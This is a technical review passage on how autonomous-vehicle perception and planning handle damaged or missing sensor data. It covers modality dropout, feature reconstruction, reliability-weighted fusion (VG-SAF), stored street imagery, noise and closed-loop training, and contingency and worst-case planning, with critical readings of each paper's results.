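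In *MAMMOTH*, Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026) tested modality dropout on an off-road robot driving through forest. Their planner steers the robot using a camera, a thermal camera, lidar and the robot's own speed. In training, they hid the camera, lidar and speed inputs with a probability of 50%, and the thermal camera with a probability of 20%. They then switched off sensors and let the robot explore for 12 minutes per condition, by day and again at night.

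| Sensors | Collisions per minute, day | Collisions per minute, night |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Without camera | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Without thermal camera | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Without lidar | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Without speed | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Camera only | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The robot kept going in every condition, which an ordinary fusion network might not have managed, but most of the differences between conditions are too small to interpret. Rates of 0.7 and 1.2 collisions per minute, for example, amount to about 8 and 14 collisions over 12 minutes, and chance could easily produce that gap. At night, the robot even had fewer collisions without its thermal camera than with it. The clearest result is that collisions roughly doubled, both by day and at night, when the ordinary camera was the only sensor left.

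Kotian and colleagues don't report a planner trained without dropout either. They did train a simpler network on the same data that only concatenates the sensor features. It collided 1.7 times per minute with every sensor working, so how a network combines its inputs matters at least as much as the training it gets.

The robot averaged 0.8 m/s, slower than walking pace, and computed two plans per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 7 m between plans. The failures were also the easiest kind to handle, because the researchers knew which sensor they had switched off, whereas mud can cover a lens without any signal that the camera is impaired.

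### Filling gaps from the recent past

If a camera drops out for half a second, most of what it would have recorded was already there half a second ago. ModalPatch uses this to repair a detector without retraining it. It stores the features of the last six frames from each type of sensor. When one is missing, a small network predicts how the features have changed since the previous frame and adds the change:

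$$\hat{F}_t=F_{t-1}+\Delta F_t$$

A second network then lets camera and lidar features correct each other, with less weight on predictions that it rates as uncertain.

The researchers dropped camera and lidar frames at random and independently of each other, so both are missing 1% of the time at a drop rate of 10%, 9% at 30%, and 25% at 50%. Each pair in the table gives the mAP without ModalPatch, then with it.

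| Detector | No frames dropped | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 → 68.7 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |

Memory can supply information that modality dropout can't. At a 50% drop rate, UniBEV has both sensors, lidar alone, cameras alone, and neither sensor for a quarter of the time each. If its score were the average over these four cases, even a perfect response to each loss would give only about 39. With ModalPatch, it scored 46. Detection scores don't average exactly this way, but the comparison suggests that the stored frames let the detector keep track of objects when both sensors are out.

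These gaps were short. When half the frames are dropped at random, the average gap lasts two frames, or about a second at the usual nuScenes spacing, and only one gap in 64 lasts more than six. During a longer gap, ModalPatch predicts from its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up. It also can't recover a pedestrian who stepped out after the last good frame. The method therefore suits brief dropouts, such as those from a loose cable, better than the complete failure of a lidar. ModalPatch slowed the detectors from 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second on average.

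### Filling gaps from neighbouring cameras

The views of the cameras around a car usually overlap a little, so when one camera is lost, its neighbours still capture the edges of its view. *M²-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) joins these two edges with a learned placeholder for the middle and trains a network to reconstruct the missing camera's features. A second module compares the result with stored typical features for each class, such as cars or road surface, and adjusts ambiguous areas to match them more closely.

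Lin and colleagues' system predicts occupancy by dividing the surroundings into half-metre blocks and labelling each as empty or as part of a class of object. The geometry score is the volume occupied in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the volume occupied in either. The class score is the same ratio calculated for each class, then averaged across classes. Lin and colleagues removed up to five of the six cameras from SurroundOcc, an existing network, and compared it with a version that included their modules.

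| Missing cameras | Geometry, SurroundOcc (%) | Geometry, M²-Occ (%) | Class score, SurroundOcc (%) | Class score, M²-Occ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 26.2 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With all six cameras, SurroundOcc scored 31.2% for geometry and 17.2% for classes. As more cameras go missing, M²-Occ's advantage grows in geometry but stays small in the class score. With five cameras missing, three of the missing views have no working neighbour, so the network relies mostly on what streets usually look like.

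M²-Occ guesses large, common things well and small ones badly. When the rear camera was missing, it raised the score for road surface from 28.1% to 34.2%, but the score for pedestrians fell from 8.7% to 6.0% and for traffic cones from 7.4% to 5.5%. Its average score improved while its scene model got worse at the objects a car most needs to avoid. Image restoration carries the same risk.

On another network, TPVFormer, adding M²-Occ raised the pedestrian score from 17.1% to 26.7% when the rear camera was missing. But it also raised the score from 19.6% to 28.9% when all six cameras were working. Losing the camera lowered the score by two to three points with or without M²-Occ, so the reconstruction seems to have recovered few of the lost pedestrians.

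Reconstruction also increased the delay per frame, from 0.50 s to 0.77 s with one camera missing and 1.25 s with five. At 50 km/h, the car travels an extra 3.8 m in the first case and 10.4 m in the second before the scene model is ready. All these scores measure the scene model, and no planner used it.

### Weighting data by reliability

A filled gap can mislead a planner that treats the guess like a measurement. An alternative is to estimate how reliable each piece of data is and weight it accordingly. Statisticians have long combined measurements by dividing each by its variance, $\sigma^2$, which is large when the measurement is unreliable. For camera features $f_C$ and lidar features $f_L$ at the same place, this gives

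$$f=\frac{f_C/\sigma_C^2+f_L/\sigma_L^2}{1/\sigma_C^2+1/\sigma_L^2}$$

If the camera and lidar estimates are weighted by the inverse of their variances, a camera with four times the lidar's variance contributes a fifth of the result. MambaFusion uses a version of this formula with an additional weight based on signs of trouble, such as sparse lidar points or disagreement between camera views.

The formula depends on accurate variances, which the network has to estimate itself. Mohan describes UP-Fuse, which gives unreliable camera features less weight. It lost 1.2 points of panoptic quality under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong fusion system without such weighting. Under calibration drift, it stayed 4.5 to 12.6 points ahead of two competitors. These figures come from Mohan's own summary and measure how well the system labels a scene. The most detailed test of reliability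 weighting for driving is VG-SAF, which Tao and colleagues presented in August 2026.

### How VG-SAF learns where the damage is

Networks usually learn to estimate their own uncertainty $V$ by minimising

$$\frac{\ell}{V}+\log V$$

where $\ell$ is the network's error at that place. The sum is smallest when $V=\ell$, so the network learns to predict its own errors. That is a poor guide to damage. A smeared patch of plain road may still be easy to label, and a completely black patch contains no evidence from which to learn the right label.

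Tao and colleagues therefore give the network a direct label for damage. Because they damage the training data themselves, they know exactly where they did it. Their software applies one of eight camera faults (mud, flare, motion blur and so on) or five lidar faults (such as a blocked wedge or rain-like loss of distant points) and keeps the damage map $M$ (0 for untouched, 1 for destroyed). The network processes the clean and the damaged version of the same frame, and training pushes its uncertainty on the damaged version towards

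$$\log V_{\text{target}}=\log V_{\text{clean}}+\alpha M$$

With $\alpha=3$, a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times its clean uncertainty, and a half-damaged one 4.5 times. The lidar's object detector uses $\alpha=4.6$, so a destroyed spot should have 100 times its clean uncertainty. Training also reduces the penalty for wrong answers in damaged areas, so the network isn't forced to guess labels for things the sensor didn't capture.

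On the road, the network has no damage map, so it has to estimate $V$ from the sensor data alone, using what it learned about how damage looks.

VG-SAF then freezes these two networks, one for the camera and one for the lidar, and trains the fusion step. It scales the uncertainties so that they are comparable and takes the highest value $\bar V$ within each cell. Two weights follow from it. The local gate reduces the influence of a single cell:

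$$A^{\text{loc}}=e^{-\eta^{\text{loc}}\bar V}$$

The trust weight divides influence between the two sensors as wholes:

$$t_{\text{cam}}=\frac{e^{-\eta^{\text{tru}}_{\text{cam}}s_{\text{cam}}}}{e^{-\eta^{\text{tru}}_{\text{cam}}s_{\text{cam}}}+e^{-\eta^{\text{tru}}_{\text{lid}}s_{\text{lid}}}}$$

Here $s$ is the lower quartile of a sensor's uncertainties, the value that a quarter of its cells stay below. A few muddy cells hardly change it, so the camera's trust weight drops only when most of its image is bad. The network learns the gains $\eta$ separately for each sensor. Finally, VG-SAF converts the trust weight $t$ to $0.15+0.7\,t$, so that neither sensor's weight falls below 15%, and multiplies the result by the local gate.

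### One cell with numbers

Tao and colleagues don't report the learned gains, so suppose $\eta^{\text{loc}}$ is 0.2 and $\eta^{\text{tru}}$ is 0.1 for both sensors. Suppose also that every clean cell has an uncertainty of 2 and that the network reaches its training target exactly.

Mud now covers one camera cell with a severity of 0.8. The cell's uncertainty rises to $2e^{3\times 0.8}\approx 22$, and its local gate falls from 0.67 to 0.012. The camera keeps half the trust because most of the image is still clean. The muddy cell's final weight is $0.5\times 0.012=0.006$, so it contributes almost nothing to the scene model. The rest of the image still counts in full, and the clean cell beside the muddy one keeps a weight of $0.5\times 0.67=0.34$.

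In a dark tunnel, every camera cell might have a severity of 0.5. Each cell's uncertainty is then about 9, so the lower quartile is also about 9. Trust in the camera drops to 0.33, which the adjustment raises to 0.38, leaving 0.62 for the lidar. A camera cell gets a weight of 0.06 and a lidar cell gets 0.41, so the car relies mainly on lidar but still uses the camera.

| Cell | Uncertainty | Local gate | Adjusted trust | Final weight |
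|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean camera cell | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Muddy camera cell | 22 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| Camera cell in the tunnel | 9 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Lidar cell in the tunnel | 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The cells are fairly coarse, with each camera cell covering 32 × 32 pixels of a 704 × 160 image and each lidar cell covering a 4 m square of road. Because the gate uses the worst value in a cell, a speck of mud can suppress the features of a pedestrian in the clean part of the same cell. After the gate, the network averages each sensor's features over all its cells, so the planner receives little indication of where the car can't see. A separate output estimates the overall uncertainty of the path, and using it as an alarm is a topic for runtime monitors.

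### How VG-SAF drove

Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF in closed loop on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. For each route, they picked a fault and applied it to every frame, so it persisted as real mud would. The table gives driving scores averaged over three runs.

| Planner | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
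| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF beat TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. Scores vary by 5 to 7 points between runs, so with three runs each, these gaps are only about 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors. No single gap is conclusive, but VG-SAF scored higher in all three comparisons. With a damaged camera and an intact lidar, equal-weight fusion did no better than a planner that had only the damaged camera, which fits the argument that careless fusion can lose the benefit of a working sensor.

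Tao and colleagues report no scores on clean input for VG-SAF or any other planner, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. VG-SAF may lose less performance than other planners when a sensor is damaged, or it may drive better in all conditions.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the other planners trained on damaged data. It states that they used "the same training data", but VG-SAF's software adds the damage during training, so the phrase could refer to the clean recordings alone. If TransFuser's training data included no mud, part of the gap may come from that difference, and TransFuser could close that part with the same training. The test faults came from the same catalogue as VG-SAF's training faults, although the tests used new routes and random seeds and sometimes a higher severity. The researchers didn't test other fusion methods designed for damaged sensors, such as CrossFuser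 and MaskFuser.

A further experiment isolated the effect of the weights better. The researchers switched off the local gate, the trust weight or both in the trained network and measured the error in its planned positions, using random and oval patches of damage that matched none of the training faults. With half of both sensors' data damaged, the typical error was about 1.3 m with neither weight, 0.4 m with trust alone and 0.3 m with both. The weights clearly matter to this network, and most of the improvement comes from the cruder trust weight, which compares whole sensors. But the network was trained with both weights, and one trained without them might have learned to manage better than this one did with them switched off.

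Even the best scores reflect poor driving. With a damaged camera, VG-SAF's average infraction multiplier was 0.51. A single collision with another vehicle lowers the multiplier to 0.60, so the penalty on a typical 1.5 km route was worse than for one such collision.

### Where VG-SAF falls short

One limit Tao and colleagues list is that when a sensor loses its signal completely, the network is so far outside familiar conditions that the gate can no longer pick out reliable cells. They suggest adding a separate health signal from the sensor or a fallback policy. Complete loss is the case that modality dropout handles best, so the two methods could complement each other.

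The network also hardly reacts to a colour shift. Its uncertainty rose only 1.1-fold, compared with about 12-fold for mud on the lens and 38-fold for a blocked wedge of lidar. The colour shifts were mild, with an average severity of 11%, and may not harm the plan. Tao and colleagues say that only a driving test for each fault could settle this. A planner that identifies traffic lights by colour would be the obvious one to test.

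The camera and lidar uncertainties are not on quite the same scale. A total loss of signal cut trust in the lidar by 0.47 but trust in the camera by only 0.11. When both sensors were damaged, the weight on the camera grew as the damage got worse, because the lidar's uncertainty rose faster. The weight only divides trust between the two sensors, so it can't show that both are unreliable.

All the results come from simulation with artificial faults. Real mud has different textures, and it dries, runs and smears over time. Tao and colleagues haven't shown that the network would recognise it.

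### Falling back on stored knowledge of the road

Even when frost covers every camera, a planner can use an earlier, clear image of the street to account for a stop sign 60 m ahead. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) adds a memory of such images to several end-to-end planners. The memory holds one Google Street View image for every 5 m of road, each stored as a list of numbers with its location. As the car drives, the system uses the car's position and route to retrieve the next 20 images, which cover about 100 m. The memory needs 939 MB for 6.5 km² and adds 9 milliseconds to each plan.

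The planner combines its current internal state $S$ with what it retrieves from memory, $\tilde S$, through a gate:

$$S'=S+G\odot\tilde S$$

The gate $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the two states and how similar they are. The memory also contains a few learned entries that are the same everywhere. They give the planner something harmless to attend to when the stored images don't fit.

Yeon and colleagues tested GTRS-Dense, an end-to-end planner, on camera images overlaid with images of real dirt and frost. They used NAVSIM v2, which scores short plans rather than continuous driving.

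| Camera images | Score without stored images | Score with stored images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 | 5.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 | 5.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 | 5.6 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 | 11.8 |

The stored images recovered almost half of the score lost to heavy mud. Under frost, they helped no more than they did with undamaged images, so they didn't compensate for the frost itself.

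Old photographs can show where a road bends but not where other vehicles are now. On undamaged images in the benchmark's second stage, the memory raised GTRS-Dense's progress score from 68.8 to 77.1, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 91.2 to 89.5. A planner that has information about the road's layout may drive faster, which is the wrong response when its cameras can't see the traffic. Yeon and colleagues report only the overall score for damaged cameras, so it isn't clear whether the gain under heavy mud came with more collisions or fewer.

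A separate experiment corrupted the memory but not the camera input. It replaced the stored images with images from 500 m away, shifted the stored positions by the same distance, or did both.

| Stored data | Score without the learned entries | Score with the learned entries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| Wrong images | 38.5 | 45.3 |
| Wrong positions | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| Both wrong | 39.0 | 45.4 |

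The learned entries worked as intended. When given the wrong images, the planner moved 97% of its attention to the learned entries, and its score stayed slightly above the 44.9 that GTRS-Dense scored without any memory. Without the learned entries, using the wrong images was clearly worse than having no memory, but using only the wrong positions was not.

Images from a random place 500 m away are probably easy to reject. But a two-year-old image of the right street, taken before the council moved the stop line, would match the current view almost everywhere while showing the stop line in the wrong place. The planner can reject a bad memory only by comparing it with current sensor data, and Yeon and colleagues never corrupted the cameras and the memory in the same test. A car with mud on its lenses entering new roadworks would have both degraded cameras and an outdated memory.

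## How can the planner be trained or designed to tolerate bad input?

Even good fusion leaves some errors in the scene model, so the planner has to tolerate them. Engineers can include such errors in the planner's training. They can also give the planner an estimate of the scene model's reliability and have it plan for more than one possibility.

### Training on a real detector's mistakes

Most research on learned planners assumes a perfect list of objects, as Hanselmann and colleagues point out. The simplest alternative is to run the car's own detector over the training recordings and train the planner on its output. That output contains the detector's typical errors, such as one car reported at two distances, which the planner can learn to discount.

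One drawback of training a planner on a detector's output is that the human driver's recorded path sometimes contradicts the detections. If the detector adds a phantom car to the lane, the recording shows the human driving straight through it. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) warn in *Driving Through Ghosts* that such contradictions can make learning harder or produce a wrong policy. They gave the planner a top-down map that shows how uncertain each detection is, so that a doubtful phantom looks different from a clearly detected car. In the CARLA simulator, their planner got past phantoms that would otherwise have caused serious failures or overcautious driving. Training on a detector's output also ties the planner to that detector, because an updated version makes different mistakes.

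Training a planner on real perception errors doesn't guarantee good planning either. UniAD's planner learned from UniAD's own imperfect perception. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept that perception but replaced the planner with textbook methods that search for a path and check it for collisions. In 436 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator, UniAD's planner hit a car 182 times. In 31 of those cases, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented these crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could have been the cause.

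A learned planner may also have bigger problems than detector errors. *Beyond the Benchmark* tested two planners in closed loop, first with true objects and then with a detector's output. The rule-based PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of events with true objects and 79.9% with the detector's output. The learned Diffusion Planner succeeded in 56.8% with true objects and 60.7% with the detector's output. It failed so often with true objects that training on detector errors could fix only a small part of the problem.

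### Adding noise and deleting objects

Developers can also add artificial errors by shifting objects, changing their speeds or deleting some of them, either at random or with a perception error model. Small random errors in position and speed teach the planner not to react sharply to a single reading. Deletions prepare it for objects that disappear for a few frames, if it also receives earlier frames.

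Deleting an object, such as a van, from the training input can leave an example in which the human driver brakes for something the planner can't see. The network can still predict the braking if it receives the car's acceleration, because the recorded car has already begun to slow down.

*Beyond the Benchmark* found the same ego-status shortcut as in the blank-image tests, even without added noise. The paper trained a released planner further on ordinary human driving, then changed only its acceleration reading while keeping the images fixed. The planner slowed down even though the scene hadn't changed. To correct this, the paper set the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest. Training on noisy sensor data can make the shortcut worse, because the less reliable the data are, the more the network gains from using its own motion instead.

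### A law for reliance on one's own motion

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this effect in a November study of simulated robot arms, not driving. In one task the arm picks up a can and places it elsewhere, and in the other it fits a square nut onto a peg. The networks learned each task from 200 human demonstrations. The networks received the object's position with random noise added, and the arm's own position without noise.

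During a demonstration, the human moves the arm towards the object, so the arm's position gives a rough idea of where the object is. Malili calls this information the anchor. If the anchor suggests position $m$ and the sensor reads $Y$, the network acts as if the object were at

$$\hat W=m+\alpha\,(Y-m),\qquad \alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in training and $V$ is the variance of the anchor's error. Reliability-weighted fusion uses the same principle, but here the robot's own motion takes the place of a second sensor.

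The diffusion policies, networks that refine random noise into a series of actions, behaved as if the anchor were accurate to about 7 mm. With 12 mm of noise in training, $\alpha$ is 7² / (7² + 12²), or about 0.25. If the reading moves by 10 mm, the robot's next actions change as if the object had moved only 2.5 mm.

Engineers can't calculate $V$ from the demonstrations alone. For the nut task, a standard statistical model estimated the anchor's error at about 30 mm and predicted an $\alpha$ of 0.86, but the measured $\alpha$ was 0.23. Malili therefore measured $V$ from networks trained at one noise level and used it to predict $\alpha$ at others. The average error over ten predictions, all written down before the tests, was 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the standard model.

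With a low $\alpha$, a wrong reading hardly changes the next action, but this gives less protection once the network controls the arm. In the demonstrations, the arm's position reflected what a human could see. When the network steers the arm, its position carries no independent information about the object. Malili shifted the object reading by a constant 10 mm and let the robots carry out the task. In all 15 networks that gave a usable test, the error affected the robot's aim more than $\alpha$ would suggest. Eight followed the false reading almost fully and seven only partly, so the result only partly supports Malili's prediction that all of them would follow it fully.

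Noisy training also had a high cost on clean input. The table shows how often the diffusion policies completed each task with perfect readings.

| Noise in training | Can task (%) | Nut task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 82 |
| 6 mm | 88 | 70 |
| 12 mm | 65 | 43 |
| 24 mm | 22 | 43 |

When Malili tested the diffusion policies with 12 mm of noise, those trained on noise did no better on average than those trained on clean data. Noise training reduced a simpler type of network's performance on clean input by less, and on the nut task it raised that network's success with noisy readings by 17 to 30 percentage points. The drop in performance on clean input therefore depends on the type of network. It is unclear whether low $\alpha$ causes the failures, because the amount of noise in training predicts them equally well.

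Driving recordings have a similar structure, since people slow down for obstacles, so the car's speed gives a clue about what is ahead. Suppose the law holds for driving, and a planner can use the car's own motion to estimate the gap to the vehicle ahead to within 5 m. Training it with 10 m of noise would make $\alpha$ 0.2. If the vehicle ahead braked and the gap became 10 m shorter than the car's motion suggests, the planner would respond to only 2 m of that change. The law may not transfer, though, because Malili used independent random noise, while a camera's errors depend on distance and on what blocks the view, and can persist for many frames.

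### Practising recovery

Another method perturbs the vehicle's own state. Developers shift the car sideways or turn it slightly in a training example, and use a path back into the lane as the correct answer. This prepares the network for the slow drift that a misaligned camera can cause. ChauffeurNet, a 2019 planner by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, is an early example. Look cites it as evidence that planners trained by imitation need such synthetic perturbations to drive robustly.

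For planners that use cameras, the training images have to be augmented too. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that leaving out this augmentation clearly worsened closed-loop driving but hardly changed the open-loop error, so a developer who ran only open-loop tests would probably conclude that it was useless.

But perturbation training has limits. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the acceleration and steering commands of five planners in nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark that gives planners the true list of objects. The noise was either independent at each step or drifted slowly enough that errors lasted about half a second. The table gives scores out of 100 at the highest noise level.

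| Planner | Method | No noise | Independent noise | Drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

All three imitation planners had been trained to recover, yet they lost 29 to 42 points under drifting noise, the more harmful of the two kinds, while CaRL lost only 7. Sensing was perfect throughout, so these figures measure how well a planner recovers after the car is pushed off course, not how well it interprets a bad image. CaRL also had an advantage because its training rewards much the same things as the nuPlan score.

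### Closed-loop reinforcement learning

In closed-loop training, the network carries out its own plans in a simulator and faces the consequences. This prepares it for its own accumulated errors instead of a set of errors that an engineer has chosen. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, isolated the effect by training the same small network in different ways. Their reward at each step is

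$$r=w\,e^{-a\,\delta/\kappa}+(1-w)\,e^{-b\,|v-v_h|}$$

where $\delta$ is the car's distance from the human driver's position, $\kappa$ is how far the human moved in that step, and $v$ and $v_h$ are the two speeds. The constants $a$, $b$ and $w$ set how strict the reward is. Dividing by $\kappa$ allows larger errors at higher speeds.

With plain imitation, the network scored 53.6 on nuPlan when other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 32.4 when they reacted to the car. Closed-loop training raised these scores to 90.4 and 86.5 but took about 4.7 times as much computing. Performance in ordinary driving suffered only slightly. On one set of scenarios with recorded traffic, the network scored 86.4, compared with 89 to 90 for three larger imitation planners, but it beat all three when traffic reacted.

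Closed-loop training may also reduce the harm from relying on measurements of the car's own motion. Giving the network the car's speed, acceleration and steering helped planners trained in closed loop but hurt imitation planners, probably because in closed loop these readings result from the network's own actions and no longer contain clues to what a human driver had decided to do.

*Beyond the Benchmark* describes a planner that, after imitation training, began each plan 0.64 m/s faster than the car's current speed. The car replanned about twice a second, so the excess could build up. The researchers then trained the planner on recorded images while letting the car's speed and position follow the planner's own plans. The offset fell to −0.07 m/s, and closed-loop success rose from 84.4% to 95.2%. The open-loop score barely changed, so performance on ordinary recorded driving did not measurably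 worsen. None of these closed-loop training experiments included damaged sensor data, so the planner could not have learned from them how to drive in conditions such as fog.

### Planning for more than one version of the scene

A planner can account for uncertainty directly instead of learning to ignore errors. Taş and Stiller (2018) argue in *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* that planning must compensate for whatever uncertainty remains after perception. This requires the scene model to give a probability that each object exists and a range of positions where it could be.

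Let $i$ be one possible version of the scene, $p_i$ its probability and $J(\tau,i)$ the cost of plan $\tau$ if that version is true. A planner that minimises expected cost solves

$$\min_\tau \sum_i p_i\,J(\tau,i)$$

while a worst-case planner solves

$$\min_\tau \max_{i\in U} J(\tau,i)$$

where $U$ is the set of versions that engineers consider plausible. The worst-case rule ignores how likely each version is, so everything depends on what belongs in $U$. If $U$ includes every conceivable error, the car may never move.

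### An object that is 30% likely to be real

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its detector reports a stationary object 30 m ahead, with a 30% chance of being real. One more second of sensor data will settle the question. The car can brake at up to 6 m/s², and the brakes respond at once. The planner has three options for that second:

- Continue at 15 m/s. If the object is real, only 15 m remain, and the car hits it at 6.7 m/s despite full braking.
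- Ease off at 1.5 m/s². If the object is real, the car then has to brake at 5.8 m/s² and just manages to stop.
- Brake firmly at 3.75 m/s², which is just enough to stop before the object.

Let the cost of a plan be the square of its hardest braking, and let a collision cost 1,000.

| Plan | Cost if real | Cost if phantom | Expected cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
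| Ease off | 33.5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 33.5 |
| Brake firmly | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The planner eases off under the expected-cost rule and brakes firmly under the worst-case rule. Under the expected-cost rule, it brakes firmly if the probability rises above 38%, and it continues at full speed only if the probability is below about 1 in 430, because a collision would do so much harm.

The worst-case rule can also be the riskier one. If engineers include in $U$ only objects that are at least 50% likely to be real, the rule ignores any less likely object and the car continues at 15 m/s.

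### Keeping a branch open

Easing off in this example is a contingency plan, which starts with one shared segment and then splits into branches for different versions of the scene. *RACP* (2024) applies the idea to the uncertain intentions of other drivers and gives the objective as

$$\min_\tau\; J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b})+\sum_\lambda p(\lambda)\,J_{\text{conting}}(\tau_{t_b:T},\lambda)$$

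where $t_b$ is the branching time, $T$ the end of the plan and $\lambda$ one of the possible intentions. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a learned model for this. It generates several short shared segments, adds several possible futures to each, and looks for a plan that works across them.

The branching time $t_b$ determines how cautious the plan is. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a branching time of zero gives a separate plan for each possibility, while one beyond the end of the plan gives a single path that must suit them all. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) warns that branching too early risks committing to the wrong branch, and calculates the latest moment at which every branch is still possible. In the 30% example, this moment comes after 0.75 s if the car keeps its speed and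 after 1.06 s if it slows down.

*RACP* assumes that the uncertainty is resolved by the branching time, but with degraded sensors this may take longer. If the object is still only 30% likely to be real after one second, the car has to brake at 5.8 m/s², even if the object turns out to be a phantom. In that case, braking firmly from the start would have been better.

*Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) describes a planner that handles detected objects that may not exist (phantoms). The planner calculates one path that ignores the object and one that reacts to it, both with the same first segment. It weights the paths' costs using the object's existence probability and the detector's error rates. However low that probability is, the shared segment must leave the car enough room to stop before the object. Phantoms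 typically disappear within half a second, so the car would often slow only slightly. The paper reports no driving tests.

### Sampling sensor noise that causes collisions

To plan for bad sensor errors, a car has to work out which errors would be dangerous in its current situation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) trains diffusion models to generate them. A simulated car crosses a four-way intersection while another vehicle arrives from the north, south, east or west, with a separate model for each direction. Given the other vehicle's measured position and speed, each model generates a sequence of measurement errors likely to cause a collision.

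The original model refines each sample in 1,000 steps and takes 25 seconds to produce 1,000 samples. Wang and colleagues trained a second model to imitate it in a single step, which cut the time to 0.28 seconds on a high-end graphics card. At each decision, the planner draws 200 samples, simulates what would happen with each and keeps the 40 in which the vehicles come closest. It then chooses the accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from the other vehicle's position in all 40:

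$$\max_{a}\;\min_{t,\,j}\;\big(|x_t-x_t^{(j)}|+|y_t-y_t^{(j)}|\big)$$

Here $(x_t,y_t)$ is the car's planned position at step $t$ and $(x_t^{(j)},y_t^{(j)})$ is the other vehicle's position in sample $j$. Close to the intersection, the model can't generate new samples, so the planner reuses the last batch and takes the most cautious acceleration required by any plausible sample.

In 130,000 simulations each, this planner had 11 collisions (0.846 per 10,000 runs) and a standard car-following formula had 29 (2.231 per 10,000), a statistically significant difference. Both were usually too slow to reach their destination in time. The new planner failed to do so in 85.6% of runs and the formula in 86.7%.

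In three of the four scenarios, only 1.4% to 2.3% of the fast model's samples caused a collision, so a batch of 200 would contain about three to five. Most of the 40 samples that the planner keeps are probably close passes, which may still be useful to avoid. The reported run time covers only the sampling, not the 200 simulations or the optimisation that follow. The method beat a formula that uses fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much a learned planner would gain.

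### Does caution make a car brake for phantoms or stand still?

A planner that allows for every possible error may brake constantly or refuse to move. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, when the researchers applied closed-loop training directly to the released planner, it collided in only 0.7% of events but stalled in 14.1%. When they first trained it on human driving from the new vehicle, it collided in 1.9% and stalled in 1.5%. Over 90 events and three training runs, that is about 2 collisions and 38 stalls without the human-driving step, and 5 collisions and 4 stalls with it. The extra caution therefore caused many more stalls, and the reduction in collisions could be due to chance.

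However, some caution reduces collisions. The *Shift & Drift* benchmark also tested planners in five cities where they had not trained. With recorded traffic, PDM-Closed and CaRL both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenarios, but PDM-Closed covered only 50% of the human driver's distance, while CaRL covered 83%. When other vehicles reacted to the car, PDM-Closed was still slower but avoided collisions in 90% of scenarios, compared with 84% for CaRL.

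All 16 of Look's textbook planners had fewer collisions per step driven than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also got further along the route. The best one started more slowly than UniAD's planner, but its advantage was smallest (4 points) where it was much slower and largest (15 points) where the two speeds were similar. Most of its advantage therefore came from where it drove and how it timed its movements. Slowness could even be harmful, because the slower planner was sometimes hit by a car steering towards it in cases where UniAD's faster planner had already passed.

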